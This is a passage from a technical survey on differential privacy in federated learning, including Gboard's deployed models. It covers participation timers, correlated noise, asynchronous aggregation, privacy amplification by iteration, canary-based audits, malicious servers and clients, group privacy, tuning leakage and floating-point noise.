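The population limits the separation. With a million devices and 6,500 per round, it cannot exceed 153 rounds, so a run of 3,000 rounds would use some devices about 20 times. Engineers control the separation with a timer on each device that lets it take part again only after one or more days. For an earlier Spanish model, a 24-hour timer gave a separation of 313 rounds and ρ = 0.81. A 144-hour timer raised the separation to 526 rounds and lowered ρ to 0.35. The exact separation is known only after training, because round speed varies.

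Pretraining each model on public web text cut the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy by about 1,000, which also strengthens the guarantee. Tree aggregation needs a fixed clipping norm, so with adaptive clipping the team could change the norm only when it started a new tree, after 128 rounds and then every 1,024 rounds. The German next-word model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds with adaptive clipping, and Xu and colleagues do not say why. Elsewhere, a fixed norm did as well or slightly better, so they used adaptive clipping mainly in small runs to find a good fixed value.

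Later models replaced the tree with noise that gives stronger guarantees. Banded noise reduced ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 for one production model with otherwise identical settings. McMahan and colleagues then compared BLT noise with the existing methods in live training. For Indonesian, ε fell from 9.29 with the tree to 3.93 with BLT noise, at nearly the same separation and with slightly better next-word accuracy. For Brazil, a run with 12,000 devices per round reached ε = 0.98. The Spanish model for Mexico launched with a weaker guarantee of ε = 11.58. By May 2025, Google had replaced all of Gboard's federated language models with differentially private ones.

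In the newer system of Daly and colleagues, the separation is known before training starts, so the BLT noise can be designed for it, whereas the older system had to rely on a guess. Their calculations show that the noise jumps whenever a longer run forces some device to take part one more time. In an example from McMahan and colleagues with a separation of 999, a device can join three times in 2,000 rounds but only twice in 1,998, so stopping two rounds early strengthens the guarantee considerably.

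### Asynchronous training

In ordinary federated training, slow phones can delay a round. With buffered asynchronous aggregation, phones train independently, and the server changes the model whenever enough updates have arrived, even if some phones started from an older model. *Unbounded Gradients in Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2022) analyses a widely used version, FedBuff, which works with secure aggregation. Meta's Papaya system trains asynchronously on phones and combines their updates in trusted hardware.

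Computing an update from an old model does not by itself weaken the guarantee of correlated noise, because clipping still limits the update to length S and the analysis already assumes that observers have seen every earlier model. Keeping each phone's contributions far enough apart is harder, because a fast phone can return after only a few server updates. The server has to count its updates since each phone last contributed and turn away phones that return too soon.

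The order of arrival creates another difficulty. If the server changes the model after every 1,000 updates, removing Ana's phone moves the next phone's update into her place and changes every later group too. Replacing her data with a blank avoids this because her phone still sends a message, but only if its response time does not depend on her data.

Experiments in *Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices* (2025) confirm that when nothing limits participation, faster devices contribute more updates and lose more privacy. Each device added its own noise. With synchronous rounds, all devices had the same privacy loss.

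With correlated noise, a client that participates again too early can have a larger total effect than the noise was designed to hide. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes this risk for clients that break the participation rules. The timer in Gboard's older system runs on the device, so the guarantee covers only clients that follow the protocol.

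## What the proofs assume about observers, attackers and users

Privacy proofs also make assumptions about what an attacker can see, whether the server and clients follow the protocol, and whether each person is a single client. Most accounting methods assume the attacker can see the model after every round, so their bounds still hold if the attacker sees less. But if the server or clients deviate from the protocol, or one person has several clients, the actual privacy loss can exceed the bound.

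### Releasing only the final model

When training runs on phones, an attacker who controls a few of them may well see most versions of the model, because the server sends the current one to thousands of devices in every round. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) names two settings where an attacker would see only the final model. A company can simulate federated training in a data centre on data it already holds, or trusted hardware on the phones can hide the model from their owners.

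Hiding the intermediate models can greatly reduce ε. In the running example with a published schedule, Ana's phone joins 10 known rounds out of 10,000, and ε is 20.3 if every model is public. Suppose instead that the server releases only the last model and that no update depends on the current model, as with a linear loss. The final model then contains ten updates from Ana, with a total length of at most 10S, and the noise of all 10,000 rounds, with standard deviation 100S. This is one Gaussian release with μ = 0.1, so ε is 0.43.

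Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, proved that later noise protects earlier participants for a much wider class of losses. Their algorithm uses one record per step, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its gradient and releases only the model after step n. Suppose two runs differ only in the record used at step t:

1. No gradient is longer than L, so with step size η the two models are at most 2ηL apart after step t.
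2. If the loss is convex and smooth and η is small enough, a gradient step never moves two models further apart.
3. The noise of each remaining step therefore has to hide only an equal share of the gap, 2ηL/(n + 1 − t).
4. The Rényi divergence grows with the square of the shift that the noise has to hide. Splitting the shift into n + 1 − t equal parts divides the total divergence by that number.

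The divergence of order α for record t is therefore at most

2αL²/(σ²(n + 1 − t)).

In a run of 10,000 steps, the first participant's privacy bound is 10,000 times smaller than the last participant's, which isn't reduced because no later steps add noise. The order of participants can be fixed and public, unlike in amplification by sampling. Feldman and colleagues suggest using public data for the final steps, so that everyone with private data benefits from later noise.

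Convexity matters in step 2. A gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance between two models by 0.9 on the loss ½w² and by 1.1 on −½w². In the second case, a small early difference can grow faster than the noise hides it. Neural network losses have regions of both kinds.

For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, each step shrinks the gap by a constant factor, so the amplification improves exponentially, according to *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019). In *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), Altschuler and Talwar extended the analysis to long training runs that reuse records. If the loss is smooth and convex and the model stays within a bounded region, the privacy loss rises at first and then stays constant, however long training continues. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed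 Objectives* (2026) analyses an alternative in which the training steps add no noise, but its proof still restricts the loss, because it relies on the structure of generalised linear models, such as logistic regression.

### Attempts to drop convexity

*Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) proves that the privacy loss levels off without convexity if the algorithm moves the model back into a bounded region after every step. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) proves a similar result by a different method. Its proof also requires the bounded region, along with a limit on how abruptly the gradient can change.

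The privacy loss settles at a level that grows in proportion to the region's diameter D for convex training losses and to D² for non-convex ones, according to *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025). This makes the bound useless for large models. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of a million parameters moves the model by about 1,000σ in one round and 100,000σ in 10,000 rounds. If the region is wide enough to leave such a run undisturbed, the final level is far above what ordinary composition gives. A small region or strong weight decay would lower it, but *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) describes such conditions as unrealistic for large neural networks.

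Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, claim a bound for federated averaging itself that needs neither convexity nor a bounded region. Their clients take K local steps of size η and add noise to what they upload, and the loss only has to be smooth with constant L. With a constant step size, the Gaussian privacy parameter μ after any number of rounds is supposedly at most

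√((ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1)), with ρ = (1 + ηL)^K,

times its value after one round. For η = 0.1, L = 1 and K = 5, this factor is 2.1.

A linear loss is a counterexample to the claim, since it satisfies the smoothness condition for every L. Suppose a client's only record pushes the model in the same direction in every round, and the replacement record pushes it the opposite way. The gap between the two final models grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, while the noise grows only as √T. After 10,000 rounds, μ is 100 times its one-round value. If the step size shrinks as 1/t and the noise does not, the total μ stays finite, but that already follows from ordinary composition.

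Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, showed that hiding the intermediate models does not amplify privacy for every loss. He constructed a non-convex loss whose gradient updates a running score, stored in the model, with the evidence from each step. The final model then leaks as much as all the intermediate models together. No one would train with this loss, but a proof for all losses has to cover it.

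Cebere and colleagues looked for less artificial cases. Their attacker chooses a sequence of gradients before training starts, sees only the final model and knows which records each step used. If the chosen gradient enters every step and always pushes a single parameter, the attack reaches the proven upper bound, so hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy. This is because, as in the linear example, the parameter's final value is the sum of all the pushes and all the noise, and that sum contains everything useful to the attacker.

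When the attacker inserts the chosen gradient at only some steps, the attack falls short of the bound. The gap closed when the attacker could also design the loss, so that the other records' gradients preserved the evidence, and the batch was large compared with the noise. With small batches a gap remained, which suggests that hiding the intermediate models gives some privacy, though less than for convex losses. Federated rounds with thousands of clients resemble the large batches.

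### Estimating the loss with planted clients

An audit can measure how much a particular attacker learns from the final model. Earlier audits repeated the training up to thousands of times, which is impractical on phones, where one run can take weeks. Andrew and colleagues need only the run that produces the model. They add 1,000 artificial clients, called canaries. Each canary picks a random direction and sends an update of full length S in that direction whenever it takes part.

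Random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if a canary did not take part, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the final model is close to zero. For a model with 4.1 million parameters, the standard deviation of this cosine is about 0.0005. Taking part increases the cosine on average. Andrew and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the canaries' cosines and calculate ε from how easily it can be distinguished from the distribution for absent canaries. For an attacker who sees every update, they use each canary's largest cosine in any round.

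A next-word model was trained on Stack Overflow posts, with 341,000 clients who each took part in one of 2,048 rounds. The last column of the table gives ε under the assumption that updates and noise add up, as they do with a linear loss.

| Noise multiplier | Proven ε | Estimate, all updates visible | Estimate, final model only | ε if updates simply add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
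| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The proven values assume that the attacker knows when the client took part, whereas the auditor must search all 2,048 rounds. This helps explain why the estimate in the last row is only 2.7. With clipping but no noise, the estimate for the final model was 4.60. A second experiment, on handwritten characters with five passes over the users, gave similar results. At a proven ε of 33.8, the estimate was 17.9 with all updates visible and 1.20 with the final model alone. The estimates rose sharply when each canary took part two, four or eight times.

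The values for the final model are close to those in the last column because a canary sends the same update whatever the current model is, so its trace in the final model is just a sum, as with a linear loss. The experiment shows that such an attacker learns little, but it does not test a client whose early influence changes how other clients' updates develop, an effect that Annamalai's loss exploits. Andrew and colleagues stress that their estimate is not a formal bound on the worst case. It is not a lower bound either, since the 382 in the first row exceeds the proven limit of 300.

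### What an audit can certify

An auditor has to allow for chance to get a valid lower bound, as in the audit of shuffled training. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a different private algorithm, also calculates a second bound with false alarms and misses swapped, and keeps the larger of the two.

The number of canaries limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can certify. If an attack identifies all 1,000 canaries, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true miss rate is below about 0.19%, which gives a lower bound of 6.2. Certifying a lower bound of 10 would take about 42,000 canaries, even with a perfect attack. For the final models in the table, the certified lower bounds were 1.11, 0.69 and 0.31.

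The lower bound on ε that an audit finds also depends on the attack. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited one DP-SGD run on small images with a proven ε of 8, with every noisy gradient visible to the attacker. Two earlier one-run methods gave lower bounds of about 3.3 and 4.7, and theirs gave 6.7. These audits use canaries, which are test records that may or may not be included in training. The earlier methods turn each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess about whether it was included, while the new method keeps the full score and models its distribution as Gaussian. It also assumes that the other records' gradients do not point along the canary's direction, which held approximately in the experiments. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses a stronger test of whether a canary was included and reports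 lower bounds up to three times higher than those from an earlier one-run audit.

A low audit result may therefore reflect a weak attack, and a longer experiment does not always solve this. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that one-run audits give valid lower bounds, but that for some algorithms these bounds seem never to reach the true ε. However, if the certified lower bound exceeds the published ε, the proof, the code or a premise is wrong, as the audits of shuffled training showed.

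### A server that breaks the rules

Secure aggregation with noise from all clients is meant to protect updates from the server, and part of that protection survives if the server is dishonest. The proof already allows the attacker to know every other client's update. The server also gains nothing in the worst case by sending a client a misleading model, as long as the client clips its own update.

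The server's choice of participants is more dangerous. Amplification by sampling gives no protection against a server that draws the sample, and a dishonest server does not have to draw at random. In the running example, it could select Ana's phone in all 10,000 rounds, which would raise her ε from 0.60 to about 5,500. It could also weaken the shared noise by filling a round with clients it controls.

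Phones can limit the damage by enforcing their own rules. If Ana's phone joins at most 10 rounds, its ε is at most 20.3, provided that all the noise is present. If half of the noise is missing in each of those rounds, ε is about 32. Three remedies described earlier also help: extra noise from every client, random check-ins so that the server doesn't make the draw, and verifiable hardware.

### Clients that send false updates

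Clipping and noise resemble a defence against sabotage because they limit any one client's effect. In the running example, a single malicious client can shift the average update by at most S/1,000, which equals the standard deviation of the noise in one coordinate.

This limit does not stop many clients who work together. Suppose 1% of all clients always send updates of length S in the same direction. In an average round, ten of them take part and move the model by 0.01S. Over 10,000 rounds, their updates move it by 100S, while the noise along that direction adds up to 0.1S. Updates from honest clients may counteract this if the model gets worse at their tasks, but they may not if the change affects only a few rare inputs.

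In the canary experiment, 1,000 clients sending random updates of full length S joined the 341,000 real clients and lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The directions of their updates were almost perpendicular, so the sum had a length of only about 32S. If these clients had coordinated on one direction, the sum would have had a length of 1,000S.

Differential privacy formally limits sabotage. With an ε of 0.60, one client can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.8, apart from δ. But for ten clients that limit is over 400, even if ε grows only in proportion to their number, and for 10,000 clients the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

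Privacy techniques can make sabotage harder to detect. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that a server would inspect for anomalies, so the server cannot check whether a client clipped its update unless the client supplies a proof. If one client skips clipping, the model may get worse, but every other client's privacy guarantee still holds, because it does not depend on what updates the rest send. The operator therefore needs separate defences to protect the model's integrity.

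### People with several devices

A client-level guarantee treats a person's phone and tablet as two clients. It also counts family members and colleagues with related data separately, although their updates may all contain the same secret. The guarantee for such a group of k clients is called group privacy.

When the schedule is public, μ and ε can be calculated directly from the Gaussian noise. In the running example, one phone that joins 10 known rounds has μ = √10 and ε = 20.3. If Ana's tablet also joins 10 rounds, all different from the phone's, μ rises to √20 and ε to about 32. If both devices always join together, they can change each sum by 2S, so μ is 2√10 and ε is about 51. This is more than twice the ε for one phone because the average privacy loss grows with the square of the change.

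If Ana owns k devices, random sampling includes a random number of them in each round. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) shows how to account for this exactly if an attacker sees every model. With Poisson sampling, the number of her devices in a round follows a binomial distribution, and the sum shifts by at most S for each device present. The worst case therefore compares a Gaussian centred at 0 with a mixture of Gaussians centred at 0, S, 2S and so on, weighted by the binomial probabilities. A privacy accountant can compose this comparison over the rounds as it does for a single client. If each round instead samples a fixed number of devices, every shift doubles, because each of Ana's devices also displaces someone else's.

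The usual alternative is the generic conversion described earlier, from a guarantee for one unit to a guarantee for k. For the running example, with the Rényi accountant and its sharper conversion, the results are as follows:

| Devices per person | One device's ε, multiplied | Mixture of Gaussians | Generic conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 10.5 |

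Multiplying the single-device ε by k understates the privacy loss for a user with k devices, because a round is about k times as likely to include at least one of them and sometimes includes several. Ganesh uses k times the single-device ε as a lower bound. In his tests, with 2,000 rounds and a sampling rate of 0.01, the true ε stayed close to that bound even where it reached about 50, while the ε from the generic conversion grew exponentially. With a noise multiplier of 1 and nine or more records in a group, a widely used program based on the generic conversion returned an infinite ε, because it needed the single-record guarantee at values of δ too small for it to compute reliably. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) reports that the two approaches agree more closely with more noise and a lower sampling rate.

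Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, derived a closed formula for the Rényi divergence of a sampled group. The generic conversion for Rényi divergences multiplies the loss by about m^1.58 for a group of m. Their formula reduces this by a factor of about m^0.58 when the noise grows in proportion to m and a round includes more than one group member on average. It is much less suitable for a few devices at a low sampling rate q. For a single client, it gives a divergence proportional to q, whereas the standard analysis gives one proportional to q², which is a thousand times smaller in the running example.

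These analyses all assume that the server samples devices independently. But Ana's phone and tablet probably charge in the same room on the same night, so they may join the same rounds. If they always did, they would act as one client with updates of length 2S, and the accountant would give an ε of about 8.3 instead of 2.3.

A service with user accounts can protect people who have several devices by combining each person's devices into one client before clipping. Otherwise, the engineers can choose the largest number of devices per person they want to cover and calibrate the noise to that number. A similar problem arises when a patient has records at several hospitals. If two hospitals each add noise that gives the patient's record μ = 1, the guarantee weakens to μ = √2 against someone who sees both updates. The hospitals may be unable to detect such patients without sharing the identities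 that federated learning was meant to keep separate.

### Training runs that nobody counts

The reported ε usually covers only the run that produced the released model. Engineers may have first tried 20 combinations of step size and clipping norm on the same clients, and the choice of the best one depends on those clients' data. In the running example, counting all 20 full runs as if they had been released raises ε from 0.60 to about 2.9.

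*Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) shows that choosing settings from non-private runs can leak private information. It also gives tighter privacy bounds for searches in which the engineer draws the number of runs at random from a suitable distribution, makes every run differentially private, and releases only the best result. If each run has a guarantee of ε with δ = 0, the guarantee for the whole search is between 2ε and 3ε, whatever the average number of runs. For Gaussian noise, the paper proves a Rényi bound that grows with the logarithm of the expected number of runs.

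These results require every trial to be private, which is hard in federated learning because private runs need thousands of clients per round. Google's keyboard team tuned its settings in smaller runs with a much lower noise multiplier, so each device in a tuning run had much less protection than a reader would assume from the published guarantee. Tuning on public data removes the need for private trials, if the best settings for that data also work on the phones.

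### Noise in computer arithmetic

The proofs treat Gaussian noise as a real number with infinitely many digits. Computers store only a limited number of significant digits, which can reveal the answer the noise is supposed to hide.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, the true answer is either 0 or 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the answer is 0, noise of 0.0123 gives an output of 0.0123. If the answer is 1, the same output would need noise of −0.9877, which has four digits. The nearest values the computer can store are −0.987 and −0.988, which give 0.013 and 0.012. An output of 0.0123 therefore proves that the answer was 0. Many negative outputs also prove it. For example, if the answer were 1, an output of −0.523 would need noise of −1.523, which also has four digits. When the answer is 0, about 35% of the outputs prove it. Using more digits does not solve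 the problem, since numbers near 0 always have finer spacing than numbers near 1. An attacker can also check millions of coordinates in a model update.

*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that standard floating-point implementations of Laplace noise can violate differential privacy. All four general-purpose systems publicly available at the time were vulnerable, and a few queries were enough to break the guarantee. Gaussian noise in floating-point arithmetic has a similar weakness.

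The remedy is to make the set of possible outputs independent of the data. A program can do this by rounding the exact answer to a fixed grid and adding noise in integer multiples of the grid spacing. The discrete Gaussian and Skellam mechanisms, which federated systems use because secure aggregation requires integers, already work this way. A server that adds ordinary floating-point noise to the sum lacks this protection, however precisely its accountant computes ε.
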